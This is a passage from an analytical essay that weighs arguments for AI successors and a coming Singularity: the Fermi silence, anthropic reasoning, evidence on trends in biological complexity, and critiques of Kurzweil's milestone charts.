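If every species built a superintelligence that killed it, as people sometimes suggest to explain the silence, there would be no biological aliens, but the superintelligences would still be there. A thousand species destroyed this way would leave a thousand successors in the galaxy, better able to cross space than their makers. The grabby model doesn't require the expanding civilisation to be biological. Likewise, *L* in the Drake equation doesn't end at a takeover if the machines go on producing detectable signals.

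AI could explain the silence only if it eliminated the civilisations that build it and left nothing behind that spreads through space. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) reports that Michael Garrett, an astronomer at the University of Manchester, suggested in 2024 that superintelligence might arrive so quickly that it destroys or destabilises civilisations before they can live securely on more than one planet. A war fought with AI could leave nothing behind if it killed everyone and wrecked the machines too, but this would have to happen in almost every civilisation. Sandberg and colleagues point out that if 99% of civilisations destroyed themselves, the remaining 1% would still leave the silence almost as puzzling.

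Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, has another explanation that lets successors survive. Our instruments can detect only technology within a certain range, and a civilisation that advances quickly leaves the range sooner. If its technology grows exponentially at rate α, and improves by a factor *R* between becoming detectable and becoming unrecognisable, we could detect it for

ln(R) / α years.

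Garrett takes *R* to be a million. A civilisation whose technology doubles every century would then be detectable for about 2,000 years, one that doubles every 25 years for about 500, and one that doubles every five years for about 100. A successor that improved itself fast enough to double its technology about every eight months would be detectable for less than 20 years. The choice of *R* has little effect on these figures because only its logarithm enters the formula.

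This is a reasonable explanation of why radio telescopes have detected nothing. Our own broadcasting went from a few powerful transmitters to billions of faint mobile devices within 50 years. The explanation works much less well for why nobody has settled the galaxy. Garrett concedes that structures built around stars to collect their energy would probably last for millions of years, and that an advanced AI might deliberately keep a powerful beacon running. Better radio technology also wouldn't hide a successor that used most of a star's output, because it would still have to give off the heat.

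Others suggest that successors choose to stay at home. Brain thinks they finish their research and go quiet. In John Smart's transcension hypothesis, they turn inward to ever denser computing, and in the aestivation hypothesis, they sleep until the universe is colder and computing takes less energy. Sergey Popov argued in 2026 that rational AI would see no point in a galactic empire if the only motives for one were prestige and romance. Much the same objection as before applies to each of these ideas, because one exception could fill the galaxy.

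Ivliev, an independent researcher, uses this objection to build what he calls the quiet expansion filter. He considers a civilisation that can run, repair and extend industry away from its home planet with little human help, a stage he guesses humans could reach in 50 to 200 years. Sending a ten-kilogram probe at 1% of the speed of light would take about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of energy, and probes at that speed could cross the galaxy in about ten million years. He argues that if the civilisation sees any risk of disaster at home and values its survival at all, a backup around another star is worth building. Some civilisations might still refuse, but he doubts that all would.

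He concludes that no old civilisation within reach of us ever got that far. He also expects successful expansion to be quiet, with small probes, archives and stores of genetic material instead of empires, so he recommends searching the Moon, the asteroids and stable orbits for small artefacts. This expectation weakens his conclusion, because the quieter the expansion, the less we can infer from the lack of evidence, and hardly anyone has looked for dormant probes on asteroids. His case for a filter will be much stronger if someone carries out those searches and finds nothing.

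### Updating three claims at once

The silence makes it hard to believe three claims together: that intelligence is common in the galaxy, that successors usually follow it, and that successors are visible to us. It doesn't show which one is wrong. Suppose the claims are independent and each has a 50% probability, so that all eight combinations of true and false are equally likely. If silence excludes only the combination in which all three are true, each claim is true in three of the remaining seven, and its probability falls from 50% to 3/7, or about 43%.

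That is a small change. The claims are also no longer independent, so evidence for one lowers the odds of the others. If astronomers discovered that intelligence was common, the chance that successors follow would drop from 43% to 33%. When the starting odds are unequal, the claim with the lowest starting odds falls the most. Someone who begins 90% sure that successors follow, 90% sure that they are visible, and 50% sure that intelligence is common should end up about 83% sure of each of the first two and only 16% sure of the third.

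This answers a difficulty in Yudkowsky's argument from the lack of aliens. Someone confident that technological species build visible successors can remain mostly confident by accepting that such species are very rare. But then the silence is no evidence that the middle state is unstable, because the sky would be just as silent if the few species that reached that state had stayed there.

Incomplete searches weaken the update further. If there is a chance *m* that astronomers would have missed the successors even with all three claims true, each claim falls only to

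(3 + m) / (7 + m).

This is about 47% when *m* is one half and 49% when *m* is 90%. *m* should be high for radio searches of nearby stars, but lower for the fact that nobody has obviously settled our part of the galaxy, unless successors are as discreet as Ivliev supposes. All three claims can also be true in the grabby model if "common" means common in the universe rather than in each galaxy, because the model's expanding civilisations arrive almost as soon as anyone could see them.

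### Why are we not machines?

The fact that we are biological also needs explaining. Dick estimated that only one civilisation in a million is still biological. If artificial minds are or will be that numerous, it seems strange that we are among the exceptions.

An essay on Edge, a website where scientists write for general readers, turns this into an argument against successors. It assumes that we are typical of intelligent beings unless we have evidence to the contrary. A randomly chosen human has a 0.1% chance of being among the first 0.1% of all humans who ever live, and the essay applies the same reasoning to "intelligent objects, human or artificial". If a much larger or longer-lived civilisation of thinking machines replaced us, we would be among the very first intelligent beings on Earth. The essay therefore considers such a replacement extremely unlikely. It gives humans an equally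 small chance of lasting many millions of years, and expects us to be gone within one million.

Suppose someone gives even odds to a world where successors never arise and one where artificial minds outnumber biological ones by a million to one. A random mind is certain to be biological in the first world and has about a one in a million chance of being biological in the second. On noticing that they are biological, this person should shift to odds of about a million to one against successors, even though they have learned nothing about computers.

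According to the essay, people ten thousand years ago would have reached a false conclusion by this reasoning, but 99.9% of all humans would be right to bet that they are not in the first 0.1%. Another of its arguments is that science relies on the same assumption. A physicist who finds an electron doesn't suppose that it belongs to a hydrogen atom a mile away, although quantum theory allows it, because that would make the observation extremely untypical.

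One reply to this argument is the self-indication assumption, which treats our existence as evidence for worlds with many observers. The world full of machines has about a million times as many minds, so it starts with a million times the weight, which exactly cancels the argument. But the same assumption favours any theory with enough observers, however absurd. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues leave it out for this sort of reason, and admit that it would undermine their result because it also favours a universe where intelligence evolves easily. Someone who uses it to defend successors can't consistently also use the fossil dates to argue that intelligence is rare.

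The other objection is that the answer depends on which minds one counts, called the reference class. If successors have no inner life, as Searle's argument might suggest, nobody could have found themselves to be one, so it is no surprise that we are not. If a successor is one vast mind per planet, a hundred billion humans will always outnumber it. And if the right class is beings who wonder whether machines will replace them, most of its members live before the replacement happens. The Edge essay rules out choosing a class to make ourselves look special, which probably excludes the last of these. It doesn't say what counts as one intelligent object, or whether an AI agent that runs for an hour and stops should count as much as a person who lives for eighty years. If it should, machines may quite soon outnumber all the humans who have ever lived, whether or not any of them becomes our successor.

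## Is there a long-run trend towards greater complexity?

Unlike reasoning about who counts as an observer, the complexity-trend argument starts from how machine minds would come to exist. It treats them as the next product of a process that has already made stars, cells and brains, and it depends on complexity having risen all along. The biologist Daniel McShea, who has spent decades testing the idea that complexity has risen, once called it "still the conventional wisdom" (quoted in *Evolution, Complexity, and Life History Theory*). But whether complexity has risen depends heavily on which of its many meanings we choose.

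### Energy flow

The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson applies a single measure to everything from galaxies to aircraft. Chaisson (2012), in *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, rejects information as a measure because it is hard to define and harder to measure. He uses energy rate density instead, which is the power flowing through a thing divided by its mass:

energy rate density = watts / kilograms.

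The Sun gives off about 4 × 10^26 watts and has a mass of 2 × 10^30 kilograms, so it emits 0.0002 watts per kilogram. An adult who eats 2,700 kilocalories a day uses about 130 watts and weighs perhaps 70 kilograms, which is 1.9 watts per kilogram. Per kilogram, a person uses energy about 9,000 times as fast as the Sun emits it.

| System | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| The Milky Way | 0.00001 |
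| The Sun | 0.0002 |
| A lizard | 0.3 |
| A human body | 2 |
| A mouse | 4 |
| A human brain | 15 |
| Human society, per kilogram of people | 50 |
| A car | 100 |
| A jet aircraft | about 3,000 |

Chaisson plots values like these against the date when each kind of system first appeared and gets a curve that rises exponentially over 14 billion years.

Chaisson's figures don't always match what most people mean by complexity. A mouse scores twice as high as a human, and birds score higher than any other animals. Chaisson replies that the human body is only averagely complex for a mammal, which is reasonable, but small warm-blooded animals also burn more energy per gram simply because they lose heat faster. He treats the energy an activity takes as a sign of its complexity, and by his numbers cutting down a tree (8 watts per kilogram) is more complex than playing the violin (5). A jet engine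 scores about 200 times higher than a human brain.

The measure also gives more efficient devices lower scores. An old 60-watt light bulb weighs about 30 grams, so it scores 2,000 watts per kilogram. An LED bulb that gives as much light on 9 watts and weighs 60 grams scores 150, although it contains far more parts. An AI chip that did the same calculations with half the power would count as half as complex.

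Society's energy rate density depends on which mass is counted. Chaisson divides the world's energy use by the mass of its people, leaving out buildings and roads, but for cars he divides by the mass of the car. Human-made objects weigh over 100 tonnes per person, and including them would cut society's figure from 50 to about 0.02, less than his figure for plants. Energy rate density clearly separates stars from living things, but it is a poor guide to finer comparisons, including whether machines are more complex than minds.

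### Parts and levels

Biologists more often measure complexity by counting parts. The number of cell types in animals rose as the major animal groups appeared and then levelled off within them, according to *Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity* (Jones, Angielczyk and Pierce, 2019). The number of bones in the skull fell over the history of the vertebrates, especially in the lineage that led to mammals, so by this measure our own heads have become simpler.

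Counting parts ignores how different they are from one another, so McShea also measures differentiation. Backbones suit this because they repeat the same element many times. A backbone is complex in his sense if its vertebrae vary a lot in shape. Another method counts the vertebrae in each region and gives a higher score when the counts are more equal. An animal with 12 vertebrae in the chest and five in the lower back therefore scores higher than one with 15 and two.

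These measures can show different trends even for the same part of the body. Jones and colleagues calculated six measures of complexity and organisation for the backbones of mammals and their extinct relatives. Four rose over time, one fell and then rose, and one showed no pattern.

The best evidence for a long-run rise in complexity is the nesting of living things, in which each new level contains the ones before it. Simple cells combined to form the eukaryotic cell, eukaryotic cells combined to form bodies, and some animals, such as ants, formed colonies that behave rather like single organisms. Prokopenko, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Biological arrow of time*, follow other biologists in putting language and culture at the end of this series, because they gave living things a new way to store and pass on information.

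The maximum number of levels has clearly gone up. But most organisms are still single cells, so the average has hardly moved.

### A rise that nothing favours

The maximum complexity of living things can rise even if nothing pushes it up. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould explained this with a drunk who staggers at random between the wall of a bar and the gutter. He always ends up in the gutter, because the wall stops him from going any further the other way. Life also started near a lower limit of complexity, since nothing much simpler than the first cells could have stayed alive.

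Suppose a thousand lineages start at the minimum, zero. At every step each lineage moves up or down by one with equal odds, except that a lineage at zero can only move up. After *n* steps the average is about

√(2n/π),

which is 8 after 100 steps. The most complex lineage has usually reached somewhere between 30 and 40, while nearly 40% of the lineages are still at four or below. If the top lineage had historians, they could look back along their own ancestors and see a long climb, although no step in it was more likely to go up than down.

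This is a passive trend. In a driven trend, upward changes are more common than downward ones in most lineages. If each step had a 70% chance of going up, the average after 100 steps would be about 40, and even the simplest of the thousand lineages would be at about 10. A trend can also come from sorting, when complex groups split into more species or die out less often, even if no single lineage tends to become more complex.

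The passive model makes acceleration hard to explain. Average complexity doubles only when the time quadruples, so it takes 400 steps to reach 16. Record complexity slows down in the same way, or rises at a roughly steady rate if the number of lineages keeps growing exponentially. The curve would steepen only if each step multiplied complexity instead of adding to it, so even the shape of a passive trend depends on the scale used to measure complexity.

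Chaisson's curve has a similar weakness, because it follows only the newest and most energetic kind of system at each date. Galaxies, bacteria and lizards still exist, but the curve leaves them out once something with a higher score appears. *Approaches to Macroevolution*, a review of large-scale evolution, credits Gould with pointing out that looking only at the leading edge is misleading.

### McShea's tests

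In the 1990s McShea worked out how to tell passive trends from driven ones. The simplest test is whether the least complex members of a group have become more complex along with the rest. If they have, something is probably driving the trend, as in the 70% example. If they are still at the wall, as bacteria are after nearly four billion years, the trend may be passive.

A second test compares ancestors with their descendants and counts how often complexity rose and fell. A passive trend should produce about as many rises as falls. The comparison has to leave out lineages near the wall because they have little room to fall. *Driven progressive evolution of genome sequence complexity in Cyanobacteria* uses only cases where both ancestor and descendant are above the average, as McShea advised.

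The subclade test examines a branch of the tree whose members are all far from the wall. If the wall alone gives the whole tree its long tail of complex species, this branch should spread evenly towards lower and higher complexity. If the branch has the same long upper tail, the cause probably operates within the branch itself.

The results are mixed. McShea compared ancestral mammals with their descendants and found no consistent increase in how much their vertebrae differed, which fits a passive trend. Jones and colleagues then measured 15 extinct relatives of mammals and 35 living species, and compared seven models of how the backbone could have changed. A random walk and a steady upward trend fitted worst. The best model had two jumps, a large one in the cynodonts, the extinct group closest to mammals, and a smaller one in the branch that now includes primates, rodents, dogs and whales.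 The first jump coincides with signs of a faster metabolism, so more specialised backbones may have helped the animals breathe while running. A change like that has a local cause and doesn't require a general tendency towards complexity in every lineage.

Li, Brinkworth and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion in *Divergent vertebral formulae shape the evolution of axial complexity in mammals*. Using data from 1,136 living species, they found strong evidence of a trend towards complexity, in which an increase in one lineage made further increases among its descendants more likely. However, they counted the vertebrae in each region, whereas McShea measured the shapes of vertebrae. They also estimated ancestors' anatomy from living species alone, and fossils of extinct side branches could change those estimates. Even in their reconstruction, complexity fell at the origin of the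 bats and of the group that contains elephants and sloths.

Crustaceans provide the clearest driven trend. In 2008 Sarah Adamowicz, Andy Purvis and Matthew Wills measured how far crustaceans had specialised their limbs for different jobs, such as walking, swimming and feeding, and found that specialisation had increased separately in many lineages. Li and colleagues, who include Wills, call this the only earlier support for a driven trend from such a broad study. According to *Early evolvability in arthropod tagmosis exemplified by a new radiodont*, a paper on a fossil relative of the arthropods, specialisation did rise, but the trend's origin and pace are poorly understood.

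The cyanobacteria study also reports a driven rise, this time in the complexity of genome sequences, although these organisms have remained single cells or simple filaments. One measure of complexity can therefore be driven upward while the others barely change.

Major transitions in levels of nesting were too few for Jonathan Marcot and McShea (2007) to test statistically, so they looked at smaller changes, such as whether the members of a colony had become more or less like the parts of one body. In most of the groups they studied, they couldn't show that increases were more likely than decreases, and in several, decreases were more common. Nesting is the measure with the most impressive record and the one most closely connected to the idea of a new kind of mind built on top of ours, but it shows no sign of a general push upwards.

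### Simpler descendants

Losing complexity is often an advantage. Tapeworms descend from flatworms that had guts and better senses, but an animal that lives in another animal's intestine can absorb food through its skin, so making a gut would waste energy. Fleas have lost their wings, and cave fish have lost their eyes. Animals have lost the ability to make many of the amino acids they need, and get them by eating other organisms.

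The geneticist Michael Lynch uses such cases to attack the idea that natural selection favours complexity. In *Complexity myths and the misappropriation of evolutionary theory* (2025), he criticises physicists, chemists and geologists who announce new laws of evolution without, in his view, knowing the existing theory. The biologist Jerry Coyne quotes him at length in *Michael Lynch takes apart two attempts to forge new evolutionary "laws"* (2025), on the website Why Evolution Is True. Lynch points out that eukaryotic cells have more elaborate machinery than bacteria for making proteins, but don't make proteins faster or more accurately, and grow more slowly.

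Lynch thinks cells became more elaborate mainly because selection was too weak to prevent it. In a small population, luck can outweigh a slight disadvantage. If an extra piece of DNA lowers an organism's chance of reproducing by one part in 100,000, selection will almost certainly remove it from a breeding population of a billion bacteria. Among 10,000 large animals, luck mostly decides its fate, and its chance of spreading to all of them is roughly its current frequency. Large organisms have small populations, so they accumulate slightly wasteful additions, a few of which later turn out to be useful.

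Coyne agrees with most of this, but objects to Lynch's claim that only a few lineages have become more complex. He says most multicellular organisms are more complex than their ancestors. They can both be right about the cause, because relaxed selection can make whole groups more complex. If that is what happened, we can infer very little from the increase about what selection will favour next.

McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon go further and argue that complexity should rise by default. Their "zero-force evolutionary law" (2010) holds that, when nothing opposes it, an organism's parts tend to become more different from one another. They compare organisms to a new picket fence. All the pickets start out the same, but one loses paint, another cracks, and a third grows moss, so the fence becomes more varied without anyone intending it.

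This is another random walk. If two identical bones each get longer or shorter by one unit per step at random, the variance of the difference between them after *t* steps is 2*t*. After 50 steps the typical difference is about 10 units. The difference grows without a wall, because two identical parts can only become less alike.

Selection often opposes this drift. For example, a bird whose wings grew to different lengths would fly badly. McShea and Brandon's law describes what would happen without selection or other constraints, so it is compatible with the many lineages that stay simple. But complexity in this sense includes damage and waste as well as useful specialisation, so an old fence can be more complex than a new one without working any better.

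*Evolutionary path dependence of semantic complexity* (Butterworth, Rogers and Wills, 2026) models an animal whose pairs of legs can specialise in walking, gathering food or handling it. At first, specialisation makes the animal fitter, so selection drives complexity up. Once the animal is as fit as it can be, further differences between its legs bring no benefit but keep accumulating by drift. The final complexity also depends on the path evolution takes. An animal that specialises the wrong legs early on needs more specialised parts to become equally fit, so one animal can be more complex than another without being fitter.

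### A law of increasing functional information

In 2023, a group including the mineralogist Robert Hazen and the astrobiologist Michael Wong made the most ambitious recent claim of a trend towards greater complexity. They proposed a law of nature that covers stars, minerals and living things. To state it, they needed a measure that separates useful arrangements from merely irregular ones.

Standard information theory doesn't do this. The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov defined the complexity of a string as the length of its shortest description, so a random string is the most complex of all. The biologist Jack Szostak suggested in 2003 that scientists should ask instead how rare it is for an arrangement to do a given job. If *F* is the fraction of all possible arrangements that do the job at least as well, the functional information in bits is

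I = −log₂ F.

A strand of RNA ten units long has 4^10, or 1,048,576, possible sequences. If 1,000 of them can bind a particular molecule strongly enough, *F* is about one in 1,049 and the functional information is about 10 bits. If only one can, it is 20 bits, the maximum for a strand of that length. Szostak made large numbers of RNA strands, picked out the ones that bound best, mutated them and repeated the process. The functional information of the selected strands approached the theoretical maximum.

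Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023), in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, generalise from this, claiming that a system's functional information will rise whenever the system can take many forms and some process keeps those that work better. For a rock, "working" means lasting. The oldest minerals include about 20 kinds that formed around dying stars, and Earth now has more than 5,900. The number of elements similarly grew from three (hydrogen, helium and a little lithium) to more than 100. Living things also have to keep processes going, such as feeding and copying themselves, and can gain by developing new ones.

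The law is supposed to work alongside the second law of thermodynamics, under which disorder increases in a closed system. Hazen and Wong developed the idea in their book *Time's Second Arrow*. In a summary by Carnegie Science, where they work, they describe evolution as universal and under way since the Big Bang.

Quanta Magazine's *Why Everything in the Universe Turns More Complex* (2025) quotes the astrobiologist Sara Walker, who helped develop a rival theory of complexity. She said there was no objective way to test the law, and asked what an experiment would look for. Hazen conceded that nobody can calculate the functional information of even a single cell, but replied that astronomers can't calculate the exact motions of the asteroid belt either, and they can still steer spacecraft through it. The comparison is weak, because astronomers can check their approximations by measuring where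 the spacecraft goes.

Lynch objects that Wong and colleagues give no usable definition of function or information, and no method or data to support their law. They present gene duplication as an example of rising complexity. After a gene duplicates, each copy may lose part of its original job, so the organism needs both. Lynch says this burdens the organism with an extra gene that can go wrong, and that it happens mainly where selection is weak.

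In 2024 Meredith Root-Bernstein objected that simple organisms are everywhere and that the law does not account for them. Wong, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Root-Bernstein*, answered that most of the universe is in a simple state and that their law allows for this. Atoms and minerals have only so many stable forms, so their complexity levels off. Life is perhaps the only system they know of whose complexity keeps increasing. They added that bacteria look simple only when considered individually, because most live in communities whose members share food and divide up work.

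With this reply, the trend argument loses much of its support. If the complexity of stars and minerals levels off while that of life keeps rising, the history from the Big Bang to the present consists of several processes rather than a single upward one. Each later process started because an earlier one had supplied its materials.

The law is also close to true by definition. If a process keeps the arrangements that do a job best, the survivors will do it better than most possible arrangements, which is all that high functional information means. This may be why evidence against the law is so hard to imagine. The law can also hold while a lineage gets simpler by every count of its parts. A tapeworm that loses its gut can gain functional information for living in an intestine, and Wong and colleagues say that a system can lose functions while the information for the selected one increases.

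They do propose one test, on Saturn's moon Titan, which has a thick atmosphere of nitrogen and methane and no known life. They suggest that chemistry on its surface may have come to favour graphene, a form of carbon that soaks up hydrogen, because stored hydrogen could help to replace the methane that sunlight destroys. NASA's planned Dragonfly mission could look for it. Finding graphene would support the law only if scientists could also show that it was there because of its effect on the methane, and not because ordinary reactions happen to produce it.

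The idea may be more useful on a smaller scale. *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution* (2026) critiques and refines it, and considers tumours and microbial communities, which can persist and change in an organised way without reproducing as whole units.

### Coffee, cream and sunlight

Physics gives a reason to doubt that complexity can rise forever. When cream is first poured on top of black coffee, the cup is easy to describe, with cream above and coffee below. As the two mix, the cream forms swirls and tendrils that would take a long time to describe. Once they are fully mixed, the cup is easy to describe again because everything is the same brown. The disorder of the mixture increases throughout, while its complexity rises and then falls.

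Scott Aaronson, Sean Carroll and Lauren Ouellette (2014) measured this with a simple computer model, the coffee automaton. It is a grid of cells that starts with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. At each step, the program swaps two neighbouring cells that hold different liquids. To estimate disorder, they compressed a file that listed every cell, since a more random grid compresses less. To estimate complexity, they blurred the picture by averaging nearby cells before compressing it. Blurring removes the random detail, so a fully mixed cup becomes a uniform picture that compresses to a very small file.

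Disorder rose steadily, while complexity rose to a peak and then fell. The peak was roughly proportional to the width of the cup. In another version, where the particles moved independently and could share a cell, complexity provably never becomes large. So a closed system may not become complex on its way to disorder, and if it does, it will not stay complex.

The usual reply is that living things are not closed systems. Earth takes in energy from the Sun and radiates it to space as heat, sending out about 20 low-energy photons for every photon it receives. This exports disorder, so organisms can become more ordered while the total disorder of the universe increases. The same is true of a hurricane or a star. Wong and colleagues point out that anything that lasts by being active must be an open system.

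This reply is correct, but it shows only that complexity can rise on Earth. The Moon gets as much sunlight per square metre and has no living things. *Complexity, Natural Selection and the Evolution of Life and Humans* mentions Wolpert's bolder suggestion that the second law might itself drive open systems to become more ordered. If that were true in general, the Moon's lack of life would be hard to explain without saying what else a place needs, such as liquid water and a suitable chemistry. Those conditions would then account for much of the increase in order.

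If the universe behaves like the cup, its complexity will also peak, then decline as the stars go out. That would rule out a law that complexity always increases, but it wouldn't count against a Singularity this century, because the decline would be trillions of years away. Nobody knows whether the peak is ahead of us, or even how to measure the universe's complexity.

### Would a real trend lead to a successor?

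If complexity does tend to rise in some sense, AI may be part of that rise. *The Universe Learning Itself* (Singh, Rushikesh and colleagues, 2025) makes a recent case for this view. It describes the history of the universe using dynamical systems, the mathematics of how things change over time. In this account, the same few patterns recur at every scale. A small unevenness grows, the system settles into a new arrangement that lasts, and that arrangement makes further kinds of change possible. Gravity turned slight differences in density into galaxies. Chemical reactions that sustained one another became life. Brains began to model their surroundings, and engineers now build machines that learn by improving their settings step by step.

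On this account, AI looks more like a continuation of natural history than an interruption of it. But Singh and colleagues don't claim predictive power across all these scales. They also leave open whether the arrival of biological and artificial intelligence together is "a generic late-time attractor or a finely tuned contingency". An attractor is a condition that a system reaches from many different starting points. Their first example of one is cosmic inflation, a burst of expansion in the very early universe that, in the models, smooths out almost any starting condition.

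To show that AI is an attractor, one would need many histories that started differently and ended in machine minds. We have only one, and we chose it because we are at the end of it. The same patterns would give an equally continuous history from the Big Bang to the tapeworm, which has only a very simple brain. That history would also have instabilities, new arrangements and new possibilities at each stage.

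The law of increasing functional information has the same gap. Quanta Magazine suggests that if the law is right, complex and intelligent life should be widespread, contrary to Mayr's view that human-like intelligence is extremely improbable. But functional information can rise for any function that selection favours, such as swimming in bacteria or cell entry in viruses, and neither of these leads towards thinking. Mayr's objection therefore stands unless someone shows that selection favours intelligence in particular. Quanta Magazine also argues that his question of why civilisation arose only once is not a strong objection, because after the jump to human intelligence, humans took over the planet too quickly for it to happen again. That explains why there is no second case, but not how likely the first one was.

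Some who welcome the law doubt that anyone could use it to make forecasts. The complexity theorist Stuart Kauffman was glad that Hazen and Wong had raised the question, but he argues that evolution keeps creating new possibilities, so that "we don't even know what can happen". Feathers, for example, did not evolve for flight, and nobody who saw the first ones could have listed all their later uses. The physicist Paul Davies agrees that we can't make reliable predictions of this kind from earlier states. If they are right, we might expect something new to follow human beings, but we couldn't say whether it would be a machine, or whether it would have a mind.

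Chaisson is the most willing to predict a successor. He thinks it inevitable, "indeed quite ordinary", that something will replace humanity as the most complex system known, although he allows that people and machines may learn to coexist. He uses "singularity" for any major milestone in cosmic history, and expects the next one to be no more important than earlier ones. His view therefore supports a next step but not a unique break. It also relies on energy rate density as the measure of complexity, and aircraft surpassed humans on that measure decades ago without taking our place.

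In the random walk, a passive trend would raise maximum complexity only slightly over Earth's remaining billion years or so. If 100 steps stand for the four billion years that life has existed, that adds another 25 steps, and the most complex lineage would typically rise from about 34 to about 38. A new record is likely, but it would be modest and could take hundreds of millions of years. A driven trend would raise complexity more, but any one lineage could still become simpler. With a 55% chance of going up at each step, a lineage far from the wall has about a 13% chance of being lower after 100 steps than at the start.

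Even a real trend can stop, and extinction is one way it could end. Wong and colleagues note that minerals nearly stop diversifying if a planet freezes, and that mass extinctions interrupt the evolution of life. They mention humanity's "flirtations with self-inflicted collapse" as a possible reason to think that our kind of inventiveness is harmful in the long run. Teilhard, by contrast, was confident that the rise could not end early.

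Technology changes faster than any of these models allow, because people choose what to build. Hazen himself says that technology takes us "way beyond Darwinism". Engineers can test a design in their heads, copy an idea from an unrelated field and reject a bad design before building it. This is a good reason to expect rapid progress towards more capable machines, but it depends on engineers and what they want, and it would be just as good if the universe had never shown any tendency to become more complex.

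## Do lists of historical milestones point to a Singularity?

Most people first see the complexity-trend argument as a chart. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil printed several versions of one called "Countdown to Singularity", on which turning points from the formation of the Milky Way to the Internet fall almost exactly along a straight line towards the present. The chart's value as evidence depends on how people chose the dates, even though it seems to avoid the problem of defining complexity by showing only dates.

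### Where Kurzweil got his dates

The version with the clearest sources uses a list by Theodore Modis, a physicist who fits S-shaped curves to all kinds of growth. In 2002 Modis collected 13 lists of major events, including Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar and one by the Nobel-winning biochemist Paul Boyer. He grouped events that lay close together and gave each group an average date. This left 28 "canonical" milestones, which he reprints in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2022). They run from the Big Bang to a milestone he dates to 1995, which combines the Internet with the sequencing of the human genome.

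Kurzweil left out the Big Bang and charted the other milestones. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone occurred, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the time by ten. Complex cells appeared about two billion years ago and multicellular life a billion years later, but the Internet came only 45 years after the transistor.

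Boyer, one of the experts behind Kurzweil's chart, expected the series to end in human extinction. His list includes two undated future milestones, in which humans first devastate the environment and then disappear.

Turning shrinking gaps into rising complexity takes a further assumption. Modis defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one, and then assumed that all his milestones were equally important. The complexity that each one adds is therefore

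constant / years until the next milestone.

On Modis's list, about 1.9 billion years separate the origin of life from the next entry, while 45 years separate the cluster containing DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy from the entry after it. By this formula, the twentieth-century cluster added about 42 million times as much complexity as the origin of life. Modis calls the equal-importance assumption an approximation, but it means that his rise in complexity only restates the fact that the gaps get shorter.

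### Two lists and one curve

At about the same time in Moscow, the physicist Alexander Panov listed what he called biospheric revolutions, from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. He plotted the number of revolutions per year, which is one divided by the gap between them in years, so his curve rises while Kurzweil's falls.

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, did the same with Modis's list and searched for the end date that gave the best fit. He got

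milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − year).

Rounding the top number to 2 gives one milestone per century around 1829, one per thousand years around the year 29, and one per billion years two billion years ago. This growth is hyperbolic, though Kurzweil calls it exponential. The curve reaches infinity in 2029, which an exponential curve would never do. Its R², a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect, was 0.9989. For Panov's list, the top number was 1.886, the end date was 2027, and R² was 0.9991.

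Korotayev had doubted both lists, and still has many complaints about their events and dates. The agreement between the lists changed his mind, because Modis and Panov had worked without knowing of each other and had no source in common. Of Panov's 30 references, 18 were Russian works and nine were Russian translations, while Modis relied on Western scientists. Only the origin of life has the same name and date in both lists. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis lists ten milestones and Panov lists seven, and few of them match.

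Korotayev doesn't expect a Singularity, though. He thinks the end date marks roughly where acceleration gives way to a long slowdown, which in his view began in the 1970s. He infers the slowdown from population and economic data, not from his equation, so readers who accept his curve can still choose between his conclusion and Kurzweil's.

### Why almost any such list fits

Suppose each milestone on a list lies a fraction *r* as far from some end date as the one before it. A milestone *x* years before the end date is then followed by one *rx* years before it, and the gap between them is (1 − r)x years. The number of milestones per year is one divided by the gap:

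rate = 1 / ((1 − r)x) = k / x, where k = 1 / (1 − r).

This is Korotayev's formula. If *r* is one half, *k* is 2. His *k* of 2.054 corresponds to an *r* of about 0.51, and his 1.886 to about 0.47, so both lists put each milestone roughly half as far from the end as the one before. He was also struck that the power of *x* was so close to one in both fits (1.003 and 1.01), but any list spaced this way gives a power of exactly one.

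An anonymous blog post, *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), had already derived nearly the same result. It describes a list maker who wants to cover a very long period but also include recent events that readers care about. The list maker would naturally use a timeline with evenly spaced marks at 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 years ago. If events are scattered evenly along it, the time from each event to the next is automatically proportional to how long ago the event happened.

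An invented example shows how little the events matter. Imagine a history of bread with milestones in 750, 1390, 1710, 1870, 1950, 1990 and 2010. These dates lie 1,280, 640, 320, 160, 80, 40 and 20 years before 2030. Each date after the first falls halfway between the previous date and 2030, so the formula fits exactly, with *k* equal to 2 and a Singularity in 2030.

Deleting every second entry leaves 750, 1710, 1950 and 2010. The gaps are 960, 240 and 60 years, each three quarters of the time remaining. The fit is still perfect and the date is still 2030. Only *k* has changed, from 2 to 1.33. The deleted entries (1390, 1870 and 1990) also give 2030 by themselves, although the two shorter lists have no event in common. Korotayev's independence argument shows that Modis and Panov didn't copy each other's events, but two people can choose different events and still space them alike.

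The milestones' labels don't affect the calculation. Modis's 2022 reprint dates agriculture to 19,200 years ago and "techniques for starting fire" to 11,000 years ago. Korotayev traces this to a misprint that swapped the two labels, and correcting it doesn't move any point on the chart.

The very high R² is also less impressive than it looks. In Modis's list, the gap after the first mammals takes up 34% of the time then remaining, and the gap after the first stone tools takes up 75%. The formula requires this share to be constant, so it is sometimes badly wrong. But errors of this size lower R² only from 1 to about 0.999, because the gaps range from 45 years to six billion years and are compared on a logarithmic scale. Modis himself had warned about this kind of statistic in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), which points out that a nearly vertical line and a nearly horizontal one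 are perfectly correlated, although either would be a terrible description of the other.

People have a reason to space milestones evenly on a logarithmic scale even if the spacing doesn't reflect a real pattern in history. This weakens a reply Korotayev could make, which is that nobody forced Modis or Panov to space their milestones this way. A list with one event per century would show no acceleration, so he could argue that the even spacing is perhaps itself the discovery.

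### What sets the end date

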